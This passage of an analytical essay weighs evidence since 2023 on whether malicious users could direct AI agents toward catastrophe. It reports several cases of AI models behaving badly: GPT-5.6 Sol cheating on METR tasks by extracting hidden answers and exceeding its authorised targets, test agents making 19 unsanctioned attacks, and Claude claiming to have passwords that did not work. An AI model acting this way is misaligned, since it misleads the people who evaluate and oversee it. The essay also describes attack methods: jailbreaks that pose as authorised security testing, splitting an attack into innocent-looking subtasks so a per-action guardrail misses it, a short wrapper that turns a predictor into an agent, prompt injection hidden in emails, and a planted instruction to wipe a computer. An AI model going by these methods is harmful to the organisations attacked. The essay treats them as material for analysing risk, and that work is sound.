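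That is a tenfold increase every year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, had calculated the same rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024, and attributed the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing budgets. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

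The trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at a 40-hour week could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. METR (2026) had described a similar problem in March. Its set of about 230 tasks included none longer than 30 hours, so a few long tasks strongly influenced the results for the best models.

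Equal multiples may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

Cheating causes the largest discrepancy. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes broke the rules to get a better score, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counted these attempts as failures, which gave the horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes would have raised it above 270 hours. A user who wanted a working program would also consider the cheating a failure, but an attacker might not, since much of hacking involves getting hold of hidden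 information.

METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest that a malicious user would gain less from repeated attempts than the model's average success rate implies. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the mixed tasks, that falls to 62.5 per cent, and more attempts could not raise it above about 67 per cent.

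### A simulated company network

Hacking suits this kind of training because an attempt to break into a computer clearly succeeds or fails. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks a separate time horizon for computer security. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months.

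The AI Security Institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

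The institute then spent five months on a much harder network, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

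The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

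The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. All twelve independent runs succeeded, which implies with 95 per cent confidence a success rate of at least about 78 per cent on this network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about $11 an hour.

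Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the result shows what the model can do, not what a paying customer could get from it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup mistake gave the model extra access.

The absence of defenders in these tests probably matters most for judging the 2023 argument. With nobody watching, an agent loses only time when an attempt fails, and it can probe the network for 15 hours without being disconnected. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in such tests, since models may soon solve every passive network that testers can build. RAND also saw one model save time and money by using the progress a different model had made against the same system. A company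 that only partly repairs the damage from one attack may therefore make the next one cheaper.

Even so, agents have become much more capable since 2023, when ChaosGPT's first results were two tweets. Three and a half years later, an agent could break into a hardened network from start to finish for less than the price of a cheap laptop.

### Where agents still fail

Results from ordinary work are much less impressive. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Fortune (2026) noted that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

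OpenAI gave more detail on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents completed 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

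Agents that complete METR's week-long tests half the time fail on more than half of the three-hour jobs at OpenAI. One reason is that METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear measure of success, and the people timed for comparison were as new to each task as the agent was. A real job may depend on a conversation from last month, or on knowing what a colleague will accept.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap discredits the popular forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that agents can complete with 80 per cent reliability. His figures imply about 12 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while an extrapolation from METR's chart gives 26.7 hours. The comparison is fragile because 80 per cent is hard to reach on messy work. If 15 per cent of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible as stated,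 an agent has to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach it. If more than 20 per cent are impossible, no agent could reach it at any task length. Naam responds to the objection about impossible tasks in his paper.

Agents are weakest where nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. One would expect this because the models learned through reinforcement learning, which needs a score.

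### Months of work against resistance

A plan to cause a global catastrophe would probably take much longer than 15 hours, and people would try to stop it. Nobody has measured agents on anything like that, and the existing curves give very different estimates of how often they would succeed. For example, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert that long, might attempt a plan that would take one expert 12 weeks, or 480 hours. If the chance of failure is constant for every hour of human work, as in Ord's half-life model, the agent succeeds with probability 0.5^12, or about one in 4,000. In METR's formula, if the 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of the 50 per cent one, *k* is about 0.86 and the agent succeeds about one time in ten.

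If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 480 hours in about 13 months. That wouldn't show that an agent could carry out a campaign of several months against people, because the test tasks have no opponents. Defenders change passwords, disconnect machines and call the police, so an agent may have to abandon a plan that was working. It would also need to judge whom to trust or when to wait, and it gets little practice at this in training. A developer can run a one-hour task thousands of times and score every attempt, but can't do the same with a months-long campaign against people who respond.

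The limit is less reassuring partly because some destructive plans are not long in METR's sense. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent that can break into one company in a day could attack a thousand companies at once, and an attacker who wants widespread disruption may need nothing more. Making and releasing a pathogen is a better example of a long task, because each stage depends on the one before.

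The attacker can also supply some of the judgment. OpenAI's researchers get useful work from agents by stepping in when the agents go wrong. A malicious person could do the same, but would need enough skill to notice the mistakes and would have to stay involved for months. The evidence therefore fits a capable attacker with very good AI assistants better than it fits Bengio's hacker, who writes one page of instructions and leaves the rest to the machine.

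### Who pays for the hard part

Bengio's fourth premise was that anyone with a sufficiently capable machine can turn it into an agent with a goal of their choice. The record since 2023 supports the more precise claim that giving a capable model a goal costs almost nothing once someone has spent hundreds of millions of dollars making the model. Ordinary customers pay for that development.

Customers want agents, as Gwern predicted in 2016. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling out online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software. These uses are benign, but a model that can find out why a program fails also has much of the skill needed to find out how to break it. Customers have already funded the development of these skills, so a destructive user doesn't have to.

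Few customers need an agent that can hide from the police for a year or recruit accomplices under a false name, so companies have little commercial reason to develop some of the abilities a destructive user might want. Some of these abilities may come with general improvements in capability, but an attacker can't count on getting all of them from a product built for office work.

Customers also pay for agents that follow instructions. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good news about misalignment, but it also removes some of the protection that unreliable agents gave against malicious users, who could not be sure the agents would do what they asked.

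### Scientist AI

If the market makes agents this capable, one response is to build an equally intelligent AI that does not act. Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025. Their "Scientist AI" develops a design Bengio sketched in 2023, in which one network generates theories that explain the data and another uses them to answer questions.

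The 2025 paper divides agency into intelligence, goals, and affordances, which are the means by which a system can affect the world. A Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has as little as possible of the other two. It outputs probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that a drug lowers blood pressure, and its training rewards it only for being right about the world.

An ordinary language model learns to write what a person would probably write, including flattery and lies. A Scientist AI instead treats a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and tries to explain why they did. If a thousand web pages praise a useless medicine, the best explanation may be that somebody is selling it.

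Each question has one correct probability given the data and starting assumptions, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. Bengio and his colleagues consider this a major advantage over training by reward, where a more capable model may get better at cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

An accurate predictor could still acquire something like a goal. If people act on its forecasts, it could improve its score by making self-fulfilling ones, such as predicting a bank run. A common remedy is to train the predictor to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer.

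### Could someone wrap it?

All this makes it less likely that the system will become an agent by accident. The older objection, which Tallinn raised in 2011 and Bengio accepted in 2023, is that somebody will turn it into one on purpose. The wrapper would be short:

1. Ask an ordinary language model for 20 possible next actions.
2. For each one, ask the Scientist AI how likely the goal is to come about if a program takes that action.
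3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the data and start again.

Over 500 steps, this takes 10,000 questions, which a program could easily send. The Scientist AI would only estimate probabilities, as its designers intended, but the combined system would pursue whatever goal the user had typed.

The history of agents since 2023 suggests that a malicious user would find it harder than it sounds, though not impossible, to turn a Scientist AI into a capable agent. Auto-GPT wrapped GPT-4, which nobody had trained to act, and it performed badly. A Scientist AI would lack that training too. Choosing actions by asking the model how valuable each one is would also be difficult, because an action's value usually depends on what the agent does afterwards. With 20 options at every step, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten actions, too many to ask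 about one by one. But a superhuman Scientist AI would know vastly more than GPT-4 did, and might estimate an action's value well without checking every sequence. Someone who had its weights could also train it further by reward.

The paper proposes using the Scientist AI as a guardrail against agents that people build despite the risks. It would block any of the agents' actions that are too likely to cause harm, an approach Bengio had suggested in 2023.

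The guardrail's limit on risk has to apply to whole plans as well as to single actions. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A plan of 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.01 per cent chance, would pass every check but still have about a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. An attacker could exploit this by dividing a harmful job into small, innocent-looking parts.

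A guardrail also protects only the systems that include it, and someone who writes a malicious wrapper at home will leave it out. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can put the guardrail between the model and the customer, who cannot remove it. A firm that rents out chips can do the same if it can see what its customers run. The proposal would therefore work quite well against misuse of a hosted service, but it would do almost nothing to prevent misuse of downloaded or stolen weights.

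In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a Scientist AI. Its first donors, including Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that LawZero's early work had made him much more optimistic about finding a technical solution. His optimism deserves some weight because he had been so pessimistic in 2023, but it is not a test result. A convincing result would show that a Scientist AI guardrail catches harmful plans that ordinary monitors miss, even when the attacker knows how the guardrail works. It would also show that the guardrail doesn't block so much legitimate work that companies switch it off.

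LawZero must also pay for the difficult work of developing a capable model. Its initial funds would cover only a fraction of the cost of building a leading one from scratch, and most customers who pay for such models want them to take actions.

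## 2025 and 2026: people use AI agents to attack

Some of the paying customers for AI agents are criminals and spies. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used an agent to do most of the work in a large extortion scheme. Three months later it described a state-backed group that had done the same for espionage. By the autumn of 2026, officials in several countries were warning about a rise in attacks by AI agents. These real attacks test some premises of the 2023 argument much better than others.

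### An extortionist with an agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, to attack at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal copied their files, rather than locking them as many ransom gangs do, and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid a ransom, usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

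The setup resembled Auto-GPT. The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions, which contained some preferred methods and a cover story about being an authorised security tester. The agent then looked for weakly protected networks, broke into them and sorted through what it found. It also made decisions that a gang's leader would normally make, such as which data to copy and how much to demand, which it worked out from the victim's finances. It then wrote a ransom note based on the information that victim would least want made public, such as salaries or the names of donors.

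According to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", and that one person could now do what had perhaps needed a team. But in November, Anthropic wrote that humans had still been directing the operation. Anthropic gave no figure for the agent's share of the work, but the likeliest reading is that the agent did nearly all the technical work while the criminal moved it from one victim to the next.

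Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity, but it had noticed the attacks too late to protect most of the 17 victims. It did not say what had first drawn its attention or whether any victim paid.

Extortion on this scale normally takes several people, and having to find accomplices is one of the things that holds lone attackers back. This criminal apparently worked without any. But the person seems to have already known how to commit this kind of crime, so the case is weaker evidence about amateurs. Other cases in the same report fit Bengio's unskilled hacker better. People with few technical skills used Claude to develop ransomware, and North Korean operatives held remote programming jobs although they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude.

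### Spies who approved each stage

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a much larger operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to steal secrets from roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

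The operators chose the targets and built a wrapper that ran many copies of Claude at once. To get past Claude's safety training, they claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. The wrapper also divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, so a guardrail that judges one action at a time would miss an attack like this.

Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement, it put the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. According to the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way into a network, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore supplied between 1 and 14 per cent of the working time in these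 two stages, but they used that time to approve the break-in and decide what to steal. The 80 to 90 per cent estimate appears to leave out the work of building the wrapper.

Claude made mistakes similar to Auto-GPT's imaginary user tests. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

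The group's activity was so persistent that Anthropic eventually detected it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and alerted victims and the authorities. The company first announced that the attack had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second, so the original rate was about a thousand times too high.

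Some security experts distrusted the report anyway. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. LeCun wrote on social media that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were spreading fear with dubious studies.

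Zugec's criticism was fair, because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that another company could compare with its own records. Outsiders therefore can't verify the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Tentler's doubt became less convincing a year later, when an OpenAI model took over a hardened test network in every run without human help. LeCun's complaint about motives gives no reason to think the attack didn't happen, and in any case the group had used a closed model.

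The espionage case is weak evidence of how many more people can now attack, because a government can hire as many hackers as it likes. It is better evidence of how people and AI agents divide the work. The agent did nine-tenths of the work under human supervision, which is still far from needing only a goal.

### Free wrappers

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. It found that the most dangerous users stood out for their orchestration, meaning how well they had joined models and tools into a working system, and no longer for their technical skill. This qualifies the claim that the wrapper is trivial. A wrapper of about 100 lines of code is enough to fix a bug, but an attack on 30 organisations at once seems to have needed a much better one.

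Attackers who could not build such a wrapper could soon download one. ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a network's defences with AI, came out in July 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises an article in The Hacker News, attackers were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub on 8 October. A later count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596, or 90 per cent, first appeared after the removal. Many may belong to researchers and security teams, so this isn't a count of attackers, but it does show that taking down the original achieves little once people have copies.

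Models also became easier to get. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones, and that underground markets were selling jailbroken models. In September Anthropic described new cases, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who were producing ways to break into software (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). The undergraduates are perhaps the best evidence of these for Bengio's argument, since they seem not to have needed a state's money or staff.

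### The autumn of 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers used ARTEX and similar wrappers, and the damage ranged from outages to the takeover of whole systems.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that, according to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses exploited was new, and the wrappers used tools that a typical attacker could already get. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough, and they learned immediately from failures. They were noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later wrappers might be stealthier. It thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

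These attacks partly support both sides of the 2023 dispute. Andreessen and LeCun expected defenders to have an answer, and they did, but many organisations had not put it in place, in some cases for decades. The delay in installing a defence, *d* in the earlier timing formula, was harmless as long as nobody looked for the gap, but an agent looks everywhere because searching takes it almost no effort.

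The NCSC also said that the attackers used cheap open models or bought access from people who illegally resell the services of companies such as OpenAI. Resellers weaken account checks because the company can vet only the reseller, not the person who types the request.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, said in November that his company was following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it where to look or how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. Loui said that older open models such as DeepSeek's were good enough for a skilled attacker to do this, and that attackers could get past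 a refusal by trying again in a new session.

That case is the closest of these to Bengio's hacker with a page of instructions. Google described a similar attack the same month. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the agent succeeded on its own but left plenty of evidence behind. Anthropic had also announced a first a year earlier, for an attack "largely executed without human intervention", so Google's claim to a first depends heavily on the word "fully".

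American agencies followed in December. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on 1 December, alongside similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, described campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police. The title may mislead readers of Bengio, because "super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that a presidential order requires the FBI to replace the older term with the new one. The FBI identified no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

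The FBI wants organisations to cut off stolen passwords and compromised machines automatically and have people review it afterwards, because a human response would come too late. This is a modest form of the fast automatic defence that worried Bengio's side in 2023, and the risk seems acceptable when the worst mistake is to disconnect the wrong laptop for an hour. Attackers can also hide instructions for a company's AI in an email or an invoice, the FBI warned, so a defender who installs more agents gives attackers more agents to trick.

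### How big was the rise?

Almost none of these warnings included numbers. The FBI did not say how many attacks it knew of, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to Skinner, said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks.

In late September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of security fixes. On 3 November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, still reported no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Britain's NCSC dated a marked rise to September. Victims often take weeks to discover and report a break-in, so the earlier statements may have been out of date. For the same reason, the size of the autumn rise won't be clear for some time.

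### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders have used AI too, mostly to find flaws in software before attackers do. According to Martin, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in one month. But Johnson writes that the widespread patching appears to have caused some of the outages that troubled American policymakers that month.

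Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. The earlier calculation about attackers and defenders searching the same program assumed that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it. If they don't, unfixed flaws accumulate, and an attacker who finds one in the meantime can use it. More computing power for the search would only add to the backlog. Models that also write and test fixes would help more, but somebody still has to accept each fix and every user has to install it.

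The number of fixes is also a poor guide to how safe a network is. According to the FBI, agents quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to take control of a system. The FBI therefore advises organisations to deal first with weaknesses that could lead an attacker to their most important systems, rather than in order of severity. Some of these weaknesses are not software flaws: Martin reports the NCSC's example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an attacker with AI can now find in minutes.

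David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI favours attackers for now because defenders cannot use it as freely. A hospital may have to cancel operations if its own agent crashes a server, whereas an attacker loses nothing by crashing somebody else's. Rob Joyce, formerly head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency, is more hopeful about the long run. Johnson reports that Joyce compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears away the old brush. Both could be right. Joyce's comparison fits the attacks of 2026, since most of the weaknesses were old, but it does not fit an attack that the victims do not survive.

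### Agents told to destroy or to survive

None of the attackers described so far asked an agent to cause as much destruction as possible, or to keep itself running. There are few well-documented cases of people releasing such agents since ChaosGPT, and the best-known of these agents did little harm.

The clearest example of a destructive instruction is from July 2025. Someone inserted an instruction into the public code of an extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's programming assistant, directing the agent to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. Amazon included it in an official update to the extension, which had been installed nearly a million times. A formatting error kept the instruction from running, and Amazon said that no customer had lost anything. The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's poor security, so this may have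 been a demonstration, as ChaosGPT may have been.

Agents meant to sustain themselves have mostly been commercial or artistic experiments. In 2024 the New Zealander Andy Ayrey ran Truth Terminal, a chatbot on the social network X that talked about wanting to escape. Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, though Ayrey kept control of what it could do. In February 2026 the programmer Sigil Wen published Automaton, free software for agents that must earn enough to pay for their own computing and shut down when the money runs out. An agent running nonstop would need about $8,000 a month at the $11 an hour that GPT-6.2 Astra cost in the British network test. An agent using a cheaper open model would need far less, and one that stole its computing power wouldn't have to pay for it at all.

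The small number of known cases is weak evidence that few people try, because an agent that spends a night searching for information about bombs and then gets stuck leaves nothing to report. ChaosGPT became famous because its maker filmed it.

Agents have meanwhile attacked real targets without being asked. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its hacking tests. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute knew of no real harm. These incidents are cases of misalignment, because the testers wanted an attack on a simulated target and the agents went beyond it. In Bengio's formula, they count towards PC, the chance of a dangerous accident, but not PB, the chance that someone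 orders a catastrophe.

### Access without destructive intent

The extortionist wanted Bitcoin and the spies wanted secrets. Both need the world to stay much as it is, with companies that can pay ransoms and governments that have secrets worth stealing. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed and scale of hostile actors' work but not to change their goals much.

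The attacks therefore support some parts of Bengio's argument far more than others. They are strong evidence that people with harmful aims can get capable agents and that safeguards will not reliably stop them. They also show that a malicious user can get an agent to follow orders well enough to be useful, which was uncertain in 2023. They provide almost no evidence about his premise that somebody with access will want a catastrophe.

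The evidence about access also applies to more destructive people. An agent that can find a way into a clinic's network in 90 minutes can do so as easily for someone who wants to erase the patient records as for someone who wants to sell them. Erasing them may be easier, because an extortionist also has to negotiate and collect the money, and both steps give the police something to follow. But wrecking a clinic would not be a global catastrophe, and in most of these cases a person chose the victims and directed the agent. Nobody has shown an agent continuing an attack for months after its user stopped directing it.

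More cases of this kind would not settle the matter. Suppose Anthropic had studied the people behind its 832 banned accounts and found that none wanted mass destruction. If each account belonged to a different person, Anthropic could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the share who want it is below about 0.4 per cent, or one in 280, among people already willing to misuse AI for hacking. The rare person Bengio worries about also has good reason to avoid a company that reads its logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to escape its monitoring.

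## 2026: restricting who can use the strongest models

A company that reads its logs can catch an attacker only after the attacker has started using the model. In 2026 Anthropic also tried to keep most people from using the full abilities of its strongest models, and for 19 days the US government kept nearly everyone from using two of them. Bengio had proposed a similar restriction to the Senate in 2023, licences for people who use models above a certain level of ability, and the events of 2026 were the first large trial of that idea.

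### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Any paying customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available to organisations that have passed Anthropic's checks, through one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Both cost the same, so access to Mythos depends on who the customer is.

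Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that check for risky requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that they block most biology research, writing code that exploits a flaw, and penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weak points). Customers whose requests are blocked usually get an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology.

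Large business customers can also use Mythos indirectly, without joining either programme, through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. This is close to what Karnofsky called a tool, since the customer gets a list of flaws and can't give Mythos a goal of their own. It still carries some risk, because a list of flaws in a widely used open-source program would also interest an attacker.

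The filters also stop many people who mean no harm. When the first version of Fable came out in June, Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that under 5 per cent of sessions were affected. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. According to Pogorelec, early tests of Fable 5.2 showed 40 per cent fewer biology blocks and 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1.

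If Fable 5.1 blocked biology requests about as often as the August version did, Fable 5.2 blocks about 9 for every 100 that the June version would have blocked (100 × 0.15 × 0.6). Anthropic considers the newest safeguards as robust as those in Fable 5.1. If they are also as robust as the June safeguards, at least nine-tenths of the biology requests that Fable blocked in June came from people who didn't need to be stopped.

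### Fifty partners and a Discord group

The practice began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He wrote that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Amazon Web Services, which also offered the model to approved organisations, gave the same reason in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

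Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports about 50 initial partners. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, patched 271 flaws it had found with an early version of the model.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, summarises a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private group on Discord, a chat service, got past the restriction on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for a contractor of Anthropic's. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps to train AI. They reportedly used the model continuously for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still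 had access when Bloomberg published. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if only one employee in 1,000 would pass on access, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99 per cent if 50 organisations each let 100 employees use the model (1 − 0.999^5,000). It would be about 5 per cent if each organisation had a single user.

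But the leak was small. The group got access to the model on computers that Anthropic or a supplier controlled, which is much less serious than having a copy, because the company can cut off access. A few outsiders with access are also far less dangerous than the millions of people who could have subscribed on the day of an ordinary launch. Lindner said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He gave no evidence, although a government's hackers are presumably better than a chat group.

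Nine weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had judged in April that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to develop a secret test of how well AI models can hack, and put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework would let a company give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days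 before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

Ten days later the government used a different power. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed letter", which officials can use to tell one company that it needs an export licence without writing a rule for everyone. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable or Mythos. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the department also threatened prosecution in the letter.

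Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. Anthropic had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already public. The company added that other publicly available models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak.

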